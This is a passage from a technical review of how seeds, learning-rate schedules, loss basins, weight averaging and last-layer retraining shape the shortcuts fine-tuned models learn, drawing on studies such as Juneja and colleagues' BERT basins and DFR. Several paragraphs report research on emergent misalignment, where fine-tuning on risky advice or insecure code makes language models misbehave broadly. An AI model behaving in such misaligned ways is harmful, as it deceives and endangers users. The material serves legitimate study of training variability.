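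In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions. That skill improved steadily in every run, while misbehaviour again started at different times.

These results make it risky to compare seeds at a fixed step. A run that looks safe at step 2,000 may develop the same fault with more training. Early stopping has the same weakness when the developer doesn't know how close the run is to the change.

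### Changing the learning rate instead of the seed

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for varied solutions by changing the learning-rate schedule while keeping the model and data the same. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, which causes emergent misalignment, the broader harmful behaviour described earlier. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, and others raised it again one or more times.

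A schedule that found a better solution would produce a model that learned the financial advice at least as well but behaved better elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a higher alignment score. The largest difference in score was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but only 1.5 to about 4 points on 200 or more questions. They found no run with clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower loss, and how well a model had learned the advice largely predicted how misaligned it was.

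The negative result covers one model, one dataset and a set of schedules, but not seeds. A different change to the recipe might still lead to a better solution. Changing the seed may have slightly more effect than changing the schedule. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment with insecure code, three of the five affected models became misaligned with only one of their two seeds. Some of those runs may have been close to the threshold for counting as misaligned, where chance could put them on either side. A developer who had tested the schedules on only 24 questions would probably have picked a winner that was no better than the rest.

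### Which traits the seed changes

The traits that hardly changed were mostly ones that the training examples or rewards taught directly, such as judging ordinary MNLI pairs, reasoning in Greek or following instructions. The seed had more effect on behaviour that the training left open. MNLI has few pairs like the doctor and the lawyer, so runs could judge such pairs differently and still score the same. Refusing harmful requests falls between these cases. The general examples in Dolly and Alpaca don't teach it, and fine-tuning weakened it in both open models, but by different amounts.

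This pattern is only a rough guide. MNLI also has little coverage of the kind of passive sentences found in HANS, yet all 100 models failed on them.

Developers can also train for a trait directly instead of looking for a seed that happens to produce it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied reinforcement learning to a later version of their Greek model, rewarding it for correct answers in the requested form. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24 to 2.5 per cent. In their seed comparison, that share had ranged from 3 to 41 per cent.

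The learning rate also affects how much seeds differ. In Jordan's image classifiers, doubling it from the best value raised the estimated real variance between seeds about fivefold, although the test scores looked only slightly more spread out. Jordan also cites earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning BERT-large is more stable when the learning rate rises gradually at the start and training continues for longer at a lower rate. Some of the variation between seeds is therefore a sign of an unstable training setup, and fixing it would remove many of the bad runs and leave developers with less need to choose among models.

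Longer training can also reduce differences in ordinary accuracy. The real standard deviation in accuracy among Jordan's image classifiers fell from 0.52 percentage points after 4 passes through the data to 0.033 after 64.

There is less evidence about the amount of data. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as MRPC, and McCoy and colleagues still found large differences between seeds on HANS. O'Brien and colleagues varied the amount of text about the special mode from 10 million to 1 billion tokens, and the start of misbehaviour differed substantially between seeds at every size. Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't seem to remove differences between seeds on cases that the examples don't cover. McCoy and colleagues suggest training on more kinds of sentence, which would make the results depend less on the seed.

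## Whether fine-tuned models fall into separate basins

McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models scored almost the same on MNLI but differed widely on the HANS sentences where word overlap misleads. Their HANS scores could be spread continuously, or the runs could have settled on a few distinct ways of solving the task. In the second case, a pool of twenty candidates may contain only one or two kinds of model.

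In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for such kinds among the same 100 models by measuring the loss at points between the models in weight space.

### Barrier height and the convexity gap

Two models with the same architecture have matching lists of weights, so a developer can mix them weight by weight. The straight path between models A and B consists of all the mixtures

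M(α) = αA + (1 − α)B, with α between 0 and 1.

If a weight is 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B, it is 0.4 in the model at the midpoint. Each mixture is a working model that the developer can test without further training.

The barrier height is the most by which the loss L along the path exceeds the value expected from the two ends:

BH(A, B) = max over α of [L(M(α)) − (αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B))]

Suppose two models have losses of 0.45 and 0.47, and the loss on the linear path between them peaks at 0.61 at the midpoint. The average of the endpoint losses is 0.46, so the barrier height is 0.15. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly connected and belong to the same basin.

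Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, use a common variant that subtracts the average of the endpoint losses at every point. The two versions give the same result when the endpoint losses are equal. If the loss rises in a straight line from 2 to 5 between the endpoints, Juneja and colleagues' formula gives 0 and the variant gives 1.5, although there is no hill between the models.

A barrier can also go unnoticed because the loss dips before it rises. Take five evenly spaced points on a path with losses of 0.45, 0.35, 0.49, 0.35 and 0.47. The barrier height is only 0.03, but there is a clear ridge between the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore use the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier height on any part of the path:

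CG(A, B) = max over all points U and V on the path of BH(U, V)

Here the largest barrier is between the second and fourth points, so the convexity gap is 0.49 − 0.35, or 0.14.

### Why researchers expected a single basin

Frankle, Dziugaite, Roy and Carbin (2020) studied when training commits a network to one basin. According to *Model Merging* (2026), they made two copies of an untrained network, trained them with different data orders and random image alterations, and measured the barrier between the trained copies. In a second version, they trained the network for some time before copying it. Copies of simple networks were linearly connected even if they were made before any training, but copies of larger image classifiers were connected only if they had shared an early part of training.

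*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with a 110-layer image classifier. The later the copies separated, the lower the loss on the path between them, and the shared training did not have to be long compared with the whole run.

A pretrained model is long past this early phase, so its fine-tuned versions should end up in one basin. Juneja and colleagues report that Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found this for image classifiers. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were linearly connected, but models trained from the same random weights had barriers between them.

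*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) states this experimental result as a theorem about all models fine-tuned from one checkpoint. But its proof that no barrier exists assumes that the basin is roughly convex, which is nearly the same claim.

Connectivity also depends on the training recipe. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of small networks from the same starting weights on images of handwritten digits. For networks with one hidden layer, the error rate on the path between the pair rose by 0.05 percentage points with plain gradient descent. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, it rose by 2.86 points at a high learning rate. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training reduced this to 0.23 points. Barriers were larger on harder datasets.

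BERT's standard fine-tuning recipe raises the learning rate gradually at the start, but it uses a variant of Adam, so the result for image classifiers may not carry over to it.

### Two groups among 100 models

Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst of the 100 models on HANS word overlap and measured the MNLI loss on the paths between them. Models within each group were connected to one another, but there was usually a loss barrier between a good model and a bad one.

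They then calculated the convexity gap for every pair of the 100 models, testing mixtures at steps of one tenth along the path between the two models on 512 random MNLI validation examples. They grouped the models by spectral clustering, which treats models as points in a network, links those with small gaps strongly, and cuts the network where the links are weakest. The clustering did not use HANS scores.

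It produced one group of 88 models and one of 12. On the HANS sentences where word overlap misleads, the larger group averaged 30.1 per cent accuracy and the smaller 9.6 per cent.

The smaller group behaved as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words. The larger group took more account of grammar, but that led it into a different shortcut, accepting any complete phrase of the premise as true. This shortcut fails on sentences such as "If it rained, the match stopped", which does not imply "It rained". Models in the smaller group tended to do better on such sentences, so a developer choosing between the groups has to decide which mistake matters more.

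Group membership explains only about 30 per cent of the variance in HANS scores, and nearly all the rest lies within the larger group. These estimates come from the group sizes and the standard deviations, which were 11.0 points within the larger group and 3.3 within the smaller. The larger group also contained the best of the 100 models, which scored 55 per cent, whereas no model in the smaller group scored above about 16. A developer who kept one model from each basin would probably have missed the best one.

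### Paraphrases and grammar

Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other tasks. For the first, they fine-tuned 100 BERT models to recognise duplicate questions from Quora (QQP). The stress test, PAWS, contains questions whose words have been reordered, which may change their meaning. For the second, 48 models classified English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical (CoLA), and the stress test used sentences from linguistics papers that were not used for training.

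The table gives average scores out of 100, with standard deviations in brackets. The measures differ between tasks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task and test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | 84.4 (0.2) | 83.9 (0.2) |
| MNLI, HANS word overlap | 30.1 (11.0) | 9.6 (3.3) |
| QQP, ordinary | 87.9 (0.1) | 87.2 (0.2) |
| QQP, PAWS | 43.6 (0.5) | 42.4 (0.4) |
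| CoLA, ordinary | 60.1 (1.7) | 60.0 (one model) |
| CoLA, new sources | 53.7 (1.5) | 57.6 (one model) |

The paraphrase models also fell into two groups, but the groups differed by only 1.2 points on the stress test. Ordinary scores separated them at least as well, so a developer who discarded the weakest models on held-out data would have dropped most of the smaller group. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that PAWS may not capture the real difference in behaviour between the two basins.

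On the grammar task, one of the 48 models accounted for all the substantial gaps. It also had the best score on the new sources, 2.6 standard deviations above the others' average. The score alone isn't remarkable, because the best of 48 models is typically more than two standard deviations above the average by chance. The stronger evidence is that the disconnected model was also the best one, which would happen by chance about one time in 48.

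Models in the rare basin did worse on HANS word overlap and slightly worse on PAWS, but better on grammar. A model in an unusual basin is therefore worth testing, but its location doesn't indicate whether it will perform well.

### Other explanations for the groups

A model's position relative to the two groups predicted its HANS score much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness by searching for the small weight change that raised each model's MNLI loss the most. They tested it because the models that scored poorly on HANS might have been in sharper minima, where small weight changes raise the loss a lot. That could have raised the loss on the path without any difference in strategy.

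Plain barrier height had a correlation of −0.49 with HANS scores, which was also weaker than the convexity gap's. When Juneja and colleagues halved the number of test examples, the convexity gap's correlation was still −0.65, and every model stayed in the same group.

The Euclidean distance between two models' weights worked about as well as the convexity gap, and it needs no test examples. But it may not be a safe substitute for other models or tasks. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues found little or no correlation between distance and barriers in fine-tuned language models, including BERT on another sentence-pair task.

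The groups also depend on the pretrained model and the fine-tuning procedure. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Juneja and colleagues found barriers of similar size between fine-tuned RoBERTa models but no clear groups, and the models did better on HANS word overlap. Training BERT's new final layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model shrank the gaps and removed most of the grouping.

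### Stopping runs in the wrong basin

Further training is unlikely to move a model out of the wrong basin if it is firmly inside it. Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning. Models near the boundary of the smaller group sometimes drifted towards the larger one, but models near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre.

It also means that a developer could identify the basin early and stop unwanted runs. How much compute this saves depends on which basin is unwanted. If the developer can tell after a third of fine-tuning, stopping the 12 per cent of runs in the smaller group saves 8 per cent of the fine-tuning compute, and stopping the other 88 per cent saves about 59 per cent.

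Checking which basin a fine-tuned model is in takes little compute. Fine-tuning the 100 QQP models took about 500 GPU-hours, and comparing all pairs once took 114. A new run needs to be compared with only, say, ten earlier runs, using copies saved at the same stage of training, which would take less than a quarter of a GPU-hour. On MNLI, convexity gaps in the training loss also predicted HANS scores, so the check doesn't need held-out data.

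The developer does need finished models from both basins to find out which one is wanted, so the pool must be large enough to include both. If 12 in 100 runs land in the smaller basin, ten runs will all miss it about 28 per cent of the time. If only one in 48 does, as on the grammar task, ten runs will all miss it 81 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it takes 142 runs. Counting the basins in a pool as well as the models is useful, but finding only one basin in a small pool doesn't mean that no others exist.

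### Barriers between models that behave alike

A barrier can separate networks that behave the same. For example, one network might have a single input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its input weight and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first neuron's input and output weights are both 1, and the second's are both −1. The network multiplies each neuron's output by its output weight and adds the results, which gives x exactly.

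Swapping the two neurons changes the list of weights, but the network still returns x exactly. At the midpoint between the original and swapped networks, all four weights are 0, so the output is always 0. The two networks therefore have a large barrier between them even though they always give the same output.

Real networks have many such swaps, or permutations. Reordering the neurons of one model to match the other can lower the barrier between independently trained image classifiers, and Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that reordering usually removes the barrier. According to Kiss and colleagues, Ainsworth and colleagues first demonstrated this removal only for networks 16 to 32 times wider than normal. In Kiss and colleagues' experiments with a 20-layer image classifier, large barriers remained after reordering at normal and double width. Transformers, the type of network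 behind language models, have further symmetries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports that matching these as well can reduce or eliminate barriers.

Fine-tuned models are less likely to differ only by a permutation, because they all start with the same neurons in the same order. Juneja and colleagues ran Ainsworth's matching method on the attention heads of their BERT models, and the best match it found left every head in place.

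In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' loss unaffected. They argue that two models must be mechanistically dissimilar if they lack linear connectivity even after allowing for symmetries.

To test this, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to each photograph in CIFAR-10, placed so that its position gave away the label. They trained one image classifier on these photographs and another on photographs without boxes. Moving the box to random positions greatly reduced the first model's accuracy and left the second's unchanged. The straight path between the two models had a barrier, even after the researchers matched the models' neurons.

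It can still be easy to find a curved path of low loss between two models in separate basins. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, found such paths between independently trained image classifiers of many types. Separate basins, in the sense used here, may therefore be parts of a single curved low-loss region. Juneja and colleagues found a curve of nearly constant MNLI loss between a model that did well on HANS and one that did badly, but the HANS loss rose along the curve before falling again, so low ordinary loss along a path doesn't guarantee that the models on it behave similarly.

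### Different behaviour without a barrier

Two models in the same basin can also behave differently, as the two runs of the toy bird classifier show. Both runs ended with weights that satisfy a + b = 1, which is enough to fit all the training photographs. Every mixture of the two sets of weights also satisfies it, so the training loss is zero along the whole path between them. Yet the two models give opposite answers for a bird in a street.

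Models in the larger MNLI group were well connected, but some scored 30 or more points higher than others on HANS word overlap. So a developer who finds no barriers between the models in a pool can't conclude that they will perform alike on stress tests.

Lubana and colleagues warn that if pretraining has taught a model to rely on a spurious feature, fine-tuning it on clean data may leave that reliance in place, because the fine-tuned model usually stays linearly connected to the original. They propose connectivity-based fine-tuning, which uses the lack of linear connectivity between dissimilar models to produce one with a different mechanism. On their synthetic datasets, it reduced reliance on the spurious feature more than several recent methods did. This method could add a deliberately different candidate to a pool, provided the developer already knows which feature to remove.

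### Models that can be averaged

A model soup is a single model made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned ones. Wortsman and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022, using models that shared a pretrained starting point but had different training settings. According to Kiss and colleagues, averaging improved accuracy and robustness, and the soup takes no more compute to run than one model. The method depends on having no barriers between the models, since a soup of models from two basins could land on the ridge between them. Juneja and colleagues suggest that separate basins may be why soups worked less well for text classifiers than for image classifiers.

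The ingredients of a good soup may still be a useful pool to choose from. Averaging helps most when the models differ, as with the branches averaged in *Trajectory Soup*, so a soup that beats all its ingredients is evidence of some variety among them.

Studies disagree on whether a single basin offers as much variety as several. Kwok and colleagues cite two papers that find more variety, or better combined predictions, from models in different basins, and another that finds equivalent variety within a single basin. In their own experiments, even networks with no barrier between them differed somewhat in their internal representations.

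A single basin is enough for selection if its models vary enough that one passes the stress test. On HANS word overlap, the best model was in the larger basin. On the grammar task, it was outside that basin, so a pool limited to models that can be averaged into a soup would have excluded it.

Averaging weights is also a quick way to check for separate basins. The loss barrier between two models usually peaks near the midpoint, so a developer with twenty candidates can average each of 19 with the twentieth and measure the loss of the 19 midpoint models. If the loss clearly rises at a midpoint, that candidate is worth stress-testing separately. Averaging all twenty at once is less informative because one unusual model contributes only a twentieth of the result.

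### Small changes early in training

Different seeds give different data orders throughout training, which makes it hard to tell when runs separate. To remove this source of randomness, Kwok and colleagues trained a network up to some point, copied it, made a small random change to the copy's weights, and trained both on the same data in the same order.

For a 20-layer image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier between the trained copies. A change of the same size made 0.5 per cent of the way through training had far less effect. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons didn't reduce the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions, although a better matching method might have removed some of the barriers.

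In these image classifiers, pairs of models separated by larger barriers had less similar internal representations, and pairs that differed more gave more accurate predictions when combined. A developer could use this by adding noise to the pretrained weights before each fine-tuning run. This adds negligible compute, and larger and earlier changes consistently produced larger barriers in fine-tuning too. But the benefit is uncertain, because when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned image transformers, the less similar pairs did not combine better, and the experiments did not include a stress test for a known shortcut.

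More pretraining doesn't reliably make fine-tuning more stable either. It did for image classifiers, but when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, the longest-trained version had the largest barriers on two of the sentence-pair tasks. Fine-tuning OLMo, a much larger open language model, on school mathematics problems also became less stable with longer pretraining. Kwok and colleagues speculate that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle. RoBERTa's lack of clear groups can't be attributed to longer pretraining alone, because its pretraining also differed from BERT's in other ways.

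### Larger language models

Several tests on larger language models found few signs of separate basins. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared post-training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that earn more reward. Mixtures of the two trained models matched or sometimes beat both models in accuracy, with no significant barrier between them. The test used only three points between the models, so it could have missed a narrow barrier.

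LoRA restricts how far fine-tuning can move a model. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured barriers between pairs of specialised models trained with LoRA. The barriers grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even for heavily overfitted models, and the paper concludes that LoRA keeps models in the pretrained basin. Yet 0.35 is more than twice the barrier in the worked example above. If the loss is the usual average over tokens, a rise of 0.35 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 30 per cent.

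*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared LoRA models trained to reason by different methods, with mixed results. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and an offline form of GRPO appeared to share a basin. The paper reports a sharp barrier between RIFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The loss measures how probable the final answer is immediately after the question, with no working in between. This penalises the DPO model, which writes much longer solutions before answering, so part of the apparent barrier may come from solution length. The endpoint losses also differed widely, which makes any barrier harder to interpret.

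*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) offers a possible reason why LoRA models would stay close together. It studies 18 language models, the largest with 27 billion weights, on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. LoRA changed a model's internal activity in nearly the same direction for every input. Adding one vector per layer, the same for every input, gave an average accuracy of 74.6 per cent, against 74.5 for LoRA and 62.0 for the original models. If fine-tuning mostly amounts to adding the same vectors to every input, there is little room for different seeds to produce different solutions.

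The uniform part of the change preserved 74 per cent of LoRA's gain on tasks where the model had to learn something new, such as an arbitrary letter cipher, compared with 85 per cent on the reasoning and knowledge tasks. Runs with different seeds may therefore differ more when fine-tuning teaches a rule that pretraining did not, but Gröger and colleagues did not test this.

These experiments mostly compared different methods, tasks or training lengths. None of them trained many seeds, grouped them by barriers and checked the groups against a stress test, as Juneja and colleagues did with BERT. *Task Vector Descent* (2026), which relies on models from one checkpoint staying connected, also cautions that a shared history doesn't guarantee that arbitrary fine-tuned models can be merged safely.

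A developer could run this check on 20 candidates with 70 billion weights each for about $140, plus the time needed to load and mix the weights. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs. With nine mixtures per pair and 512 examples of 500 tokens each, the test processes about 440 million tokens. At roughly two operations per weight per token, this takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The cost follows from Denain and Wu's formula, with the same utilisation and rent as before.

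## Retrained final layers and other small changes to a finished model

Every candidate in the last two sections needs its own fine-tuning run. A developer can get more candidates for far less compute by changing only a small part of a finished model, usually the final layer.

### Deep feature reweighting

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the features it should have used. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) use those features to repair the model, a method they call deep feature reweighting (DFR). They test it on several datasets, including Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images of birds pasted onto landscape photographs. In 95 per cent of the training images, the background matches the bird, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Bird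 type and background together define four groups, the largest with 3,498 training images and the smallest with 56.

1. Train the network on all the training data in the usual way.
2. Collect a small balanced set with the same number of examples from every group. These should be new examples, because reusing the training data gives worse results.
3. Freeze the network, run the balanced set through it and record the features that reach the final layer.
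4. Discard the final layer and fit a new one to the recorded features by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced samples and average the weights.
6. Compare the old and new models' accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on four datasets. The task in CelebA is to predict whether a celebrity has blond hair, and only 1 per cent of the training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI (the sentence pairs called MNLI earlier), words such as "never" are a shortcut to the answer "contradiction". The task in CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups depend on whether the comment mentions, for instance, a religion or a gender. The table compares DFR with Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst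 groups and needs group labels for all the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, original | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, original | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

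DFR did about as well as Group DRO on three datasets and 3 points worse on MultiNLI. But it lowered average accuracy by 4 to 5 points on every dataset except MultiNLI. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they are close to held-out performance. A developer who first discards candidates with clearly lower held-out performance would therefore throw out most of these repaired models. The shortcut helps on data like the training data, so removing it lowers held-out accuracy somewhat. This makes the failure partly structural in D'Amour and colleagues' sense.

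Retraining the final layer takes very little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues recorded the features of 1.2 million images once, and could then fit a new layer in minutes on one GPU. Building the balanced set takes more work, because someone has to label each example's group as well as its correct answer. Kirichenko and colleagues cite later work that avoids most of this labelling by holding back some training examples and weighting each one by the model's loss on it.

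### Skin photographs with coloured patches

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the Waterbirds experiment with similar results, then tried DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in this dataset have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and no malignant lesion does. They pasted patches onto photographs of malignant lesions to make the missing group. Their balanced set had only 240 photographs.

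| Group | Original model | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

The new layer missed far fewer cancers, but it raised the false alarm rate on benign lesions without patches from about 6 to 22 per cent. Le and colleagues report that accuracy in the worst group rose from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent, because they define the worst group as the one where the original model did worst. After DFR, a different group has the lowest accuracy, 77.7 per cent, so the lowest accuracy in any group rose by 13 points rather than 21.

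The new model also did much better on photographs with patches than on those without, for both kinds of lesion, which suggests it did not ignore patches. It may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since only malignant lesions had pasted patches.

Le and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's features. DFR set about 96 per cent of the final layer's weights to zero. Some of the discarded features responded to the patch or the edge of the image, and some of the remaining ones responded only to the lesion. But DFR also kept some of the mixed features, which responded to the lesion in photographs without a patch and to the patch in photographs with one, so the new model could still be affected by patches. This evidence comes from maps of where each feature responds, which Le and colleagues caution may be inaccurate.

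### How far a new final layer can move a score

It is possible to calculate how much a new final layer can change a model's answers without raising its training loss by more than a chosen tolerance. The layer multiplies the features x by weights w and adds the results to get a score, w·x. Suppose that the loss is half the average squared difference between the score and the label y:

L(w) = ½ E[(w·x − y)²]

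If w* is the set of weights with the lowest loss, changing the weights by δ raises the loss by exactly

L(w* + δ) − L(w*) = ½ δᵀHδ, where H = E[xxᵀ]

H is the covariance matrix of the features if each feature averages zero. If the developer accepts a rise in loss of at most e, any δ with δᵀHδ ≤ 2e is allowed. The resulting weights w* + δ fill an ellipsoid around w*. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* gives the same shape for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights.

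For an input with features g, the new layer changes the score by gᵀδ. This equals the product of two vectors, H^(−½)g and H^(½)δ, and the second has a length of at most √(2e). A product of two vectors is largest when they point the same way, so the largest possible change is

√(2e · gᵀH⁻¹g)

(If the loss is defined without the factor of one half, the 2 disappears.)

Suppose a bird classifier has one core feature, the object's shape, and one spurious feature, the background. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation in the training data is 0.95. Let e be 0.01, which is 2 per cent of the loss of a model that always outputs 0 when the labels are +1 and −1.

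- For a bird in a street, the features conflict and g = (1, −1). Then gᵀH⁻¹g = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 40, and the score can change by up to √(0.02 × 40), or 0.89.
- For a bird in a tree, they agree and g = (1, 1). Then gᵀH⁻¹g = 2 ÷ (1 + 0.95) = 1.03, and the score can change by at most 0.14.

If the original layer weights both features at one half, it gives the bird in the street a score of 0, which favours neither class. A new layer within the tolerance can raise that score to 0.89 or lower it to −0.89, while the score for the bird in the tree stays between 0.86 and 1.14. If both features are always +1 or −1, they conflict in only 2.5 per cent of the training images, so large changes to the scores of those images add little to the loss.

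| Correlation between the features | Largest change where they conflict | Largest change where they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.14 |

When the correlation is 1, the training loss does not limit the change on inputs where the features conflict, as in the toy bird classifier described earlier. The formula is exact for squared loss. For logistic regression, it is an approximation for small changes, and H gives more weight to examples with predicted probabilities closer to 0.5.

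A developer can use the formula before training any new layers, because H comes from the training features and g from a stress test item. For a contrastive test, g is the difference between the features of the two inputs. If the largest possible change is too small to alter the answer, no final layer within the tolerance will alter it.

A large value is weaker evidence. In a layer with d features, gᵀH⁻¹g averages d over the training inputs, so with the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 and e = 0.01, a new layer could change the score of a typical training image by about 6.4. But no single new layer can do that for every image, because the root mean square change over all the training images can't exceed √(2e), or 0.14.

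### Features the network never learned

A final layer can only reweight features that the network has already learned, so DFR's success depends on those features. If two inputs produce the same features, every final layer gives them the same score.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had a matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on ordinary test images, but 94 per cent when a plain grey background replaced the landscape. The network had clearly learned to recognise the birds, although pretraining on ImageNet probably helped.

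They also trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise, such as a car or a truck. In training, both halves predicted the label perfectly. A new final layer could recover the harder feature with high accuracy when the bottom half showed other digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. Its accuracy on vehicles was close to the 61.4 per cent reached by a new layer on a network trained only on the digits, so the first network had apparently learned little about vehicles. When the digit predicted the label in 99 per cent of the training images instead of all of them, the new layer nearly matched a network trained on the vehicles alone.

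Another experiment compared retraining only the final layer with retraining the whole network. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture, so they may label a cat-shaped object with elephant skin an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 classified 21.4 per cent of such images by shape. Training the whole network on images without their usual textures raised this to 81.4 per cent, while retraining only the final layer on the same images raised it to 34.0 per cent, about a fifth of the increase. Retraining only the final layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0 to 65.1 per cent.

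### Training predictors to differ

Changing the seed produces little variety when a developer retrains only a linear final layer, because ordinary training has one best solution and every run moves towards it. Using the tumour images described earlier, Teney and colleagues froze a trained network and fitted new final layers with different seeds. Accuracy on images from a new hospital hardly varied. To get different predictors, they had to change the training objective.

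Their objective uses each model's input gradient, a list of how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Two models that rely on different parts of an image have gradients that point in different directions. The objective adds two penalties to the usual prediction loss:

prediction loss + λ₁ · cos²(angle between two models' gradients) + λ₂ · (distance of each gradient from natural variation)²

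The first penalty is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. The second keeps each model sensitive to the ways real images vary, which the researchers learned from unlabelled images like those the models would be used on. For a linear final layer, the gradient is the weight vector, so the method looks for weight vectors that are perpendicular along the directions in which real features vary.

In the four-tile image task, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 62.5 per cent over four test sets, each of which made a different tile informative. The best of eight models trained with both penalties, chosen separately for each tile, reached 76.2 per cent, and 84.8 per cent after further fine-tuning. Training directly on the test conditions gave 85.5 per cent. On the tumour images, the best of 12 new final layers reached 81.6 per cent at the new hospital, up from 68.4. A developer would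 get these best-model accuracies only by identifying the best model, and the results depended heavily on which trained network supplied the features.

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) compare answers instead of gradients. Their method, D-BAT, trains one model normally and then trains a second to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data from outside the training distribution. For two classes, the penalty for agreement on an input is

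−log(p₁q₀ + p₀q₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the first model's probabilities for the two classes, and q₁ and q₀ are the second's. The expression in brackets is the chance that two answers drawn from these probabilities differ. If both models give the same class a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71, and if the second gives it 0.1 instead, the penalty is 0.20. The two models share no layers, so the second one needs a whole training run of its own.

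*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, which trains one shared network with several final layers, called heads. DivDis minimises the mutual information between the heads' answers, a measure of how well one head's answer predicts another's, on unlabelled data. A further penalty stops a head from giving every input the same answer. The developer then labels the inputs on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that answers the most of them correctly. Each training step takes about twice the compute of an ordinary one, however many heads there are, so a pool of N heads takes about P + 2F + NE in the earlier formulas.

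D-BAT and DivDis were most useful when the shortcut predicted the label perfectly in training. On images that paired digits with cars or trucks, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0 to 73.3 per cent. On a version of Waterbirds where every training background matched the bird, the better of two DivDis heads reached 82.4 per cent accuracy in the worst group, compared with 36.0 for the better of two separately trained networks. Lee and colleagues report that, with a perfect shortcut, DivDis with 4 labelled examples from the setting where the model would be used did better than DFR with 128, although DivDis also had unlabelled examples.

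The gains were less consistent on data where the shortcut was weaker. D-BAT raised accuracy from 86.0 to 88.7 per cent on the standard Waterbirds images and from 80.3 to 93.1 per cent on the tumour images. On Office-Home, a set of photographs and drawings of household objects, accuracy rose from 50.4 to 51.1 per cent, which is within the margin of error. On the standard CelebA task, DivDis reached only 55.0 per cent accuracy in the worst group, compared with 81.1 per cent for a rival method that had group labels for tuning.

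### Variety that doesn't matter

Models can satisfy a diversity penalty without differing in any useful way. When Teney and colleagues used only the first of their two penalties, many of the models relied on one or a few pixels each. They needed 1,024 such models to reach an average accuracy of 71.9 per cent, and did better with only eight models when they used both penalties.
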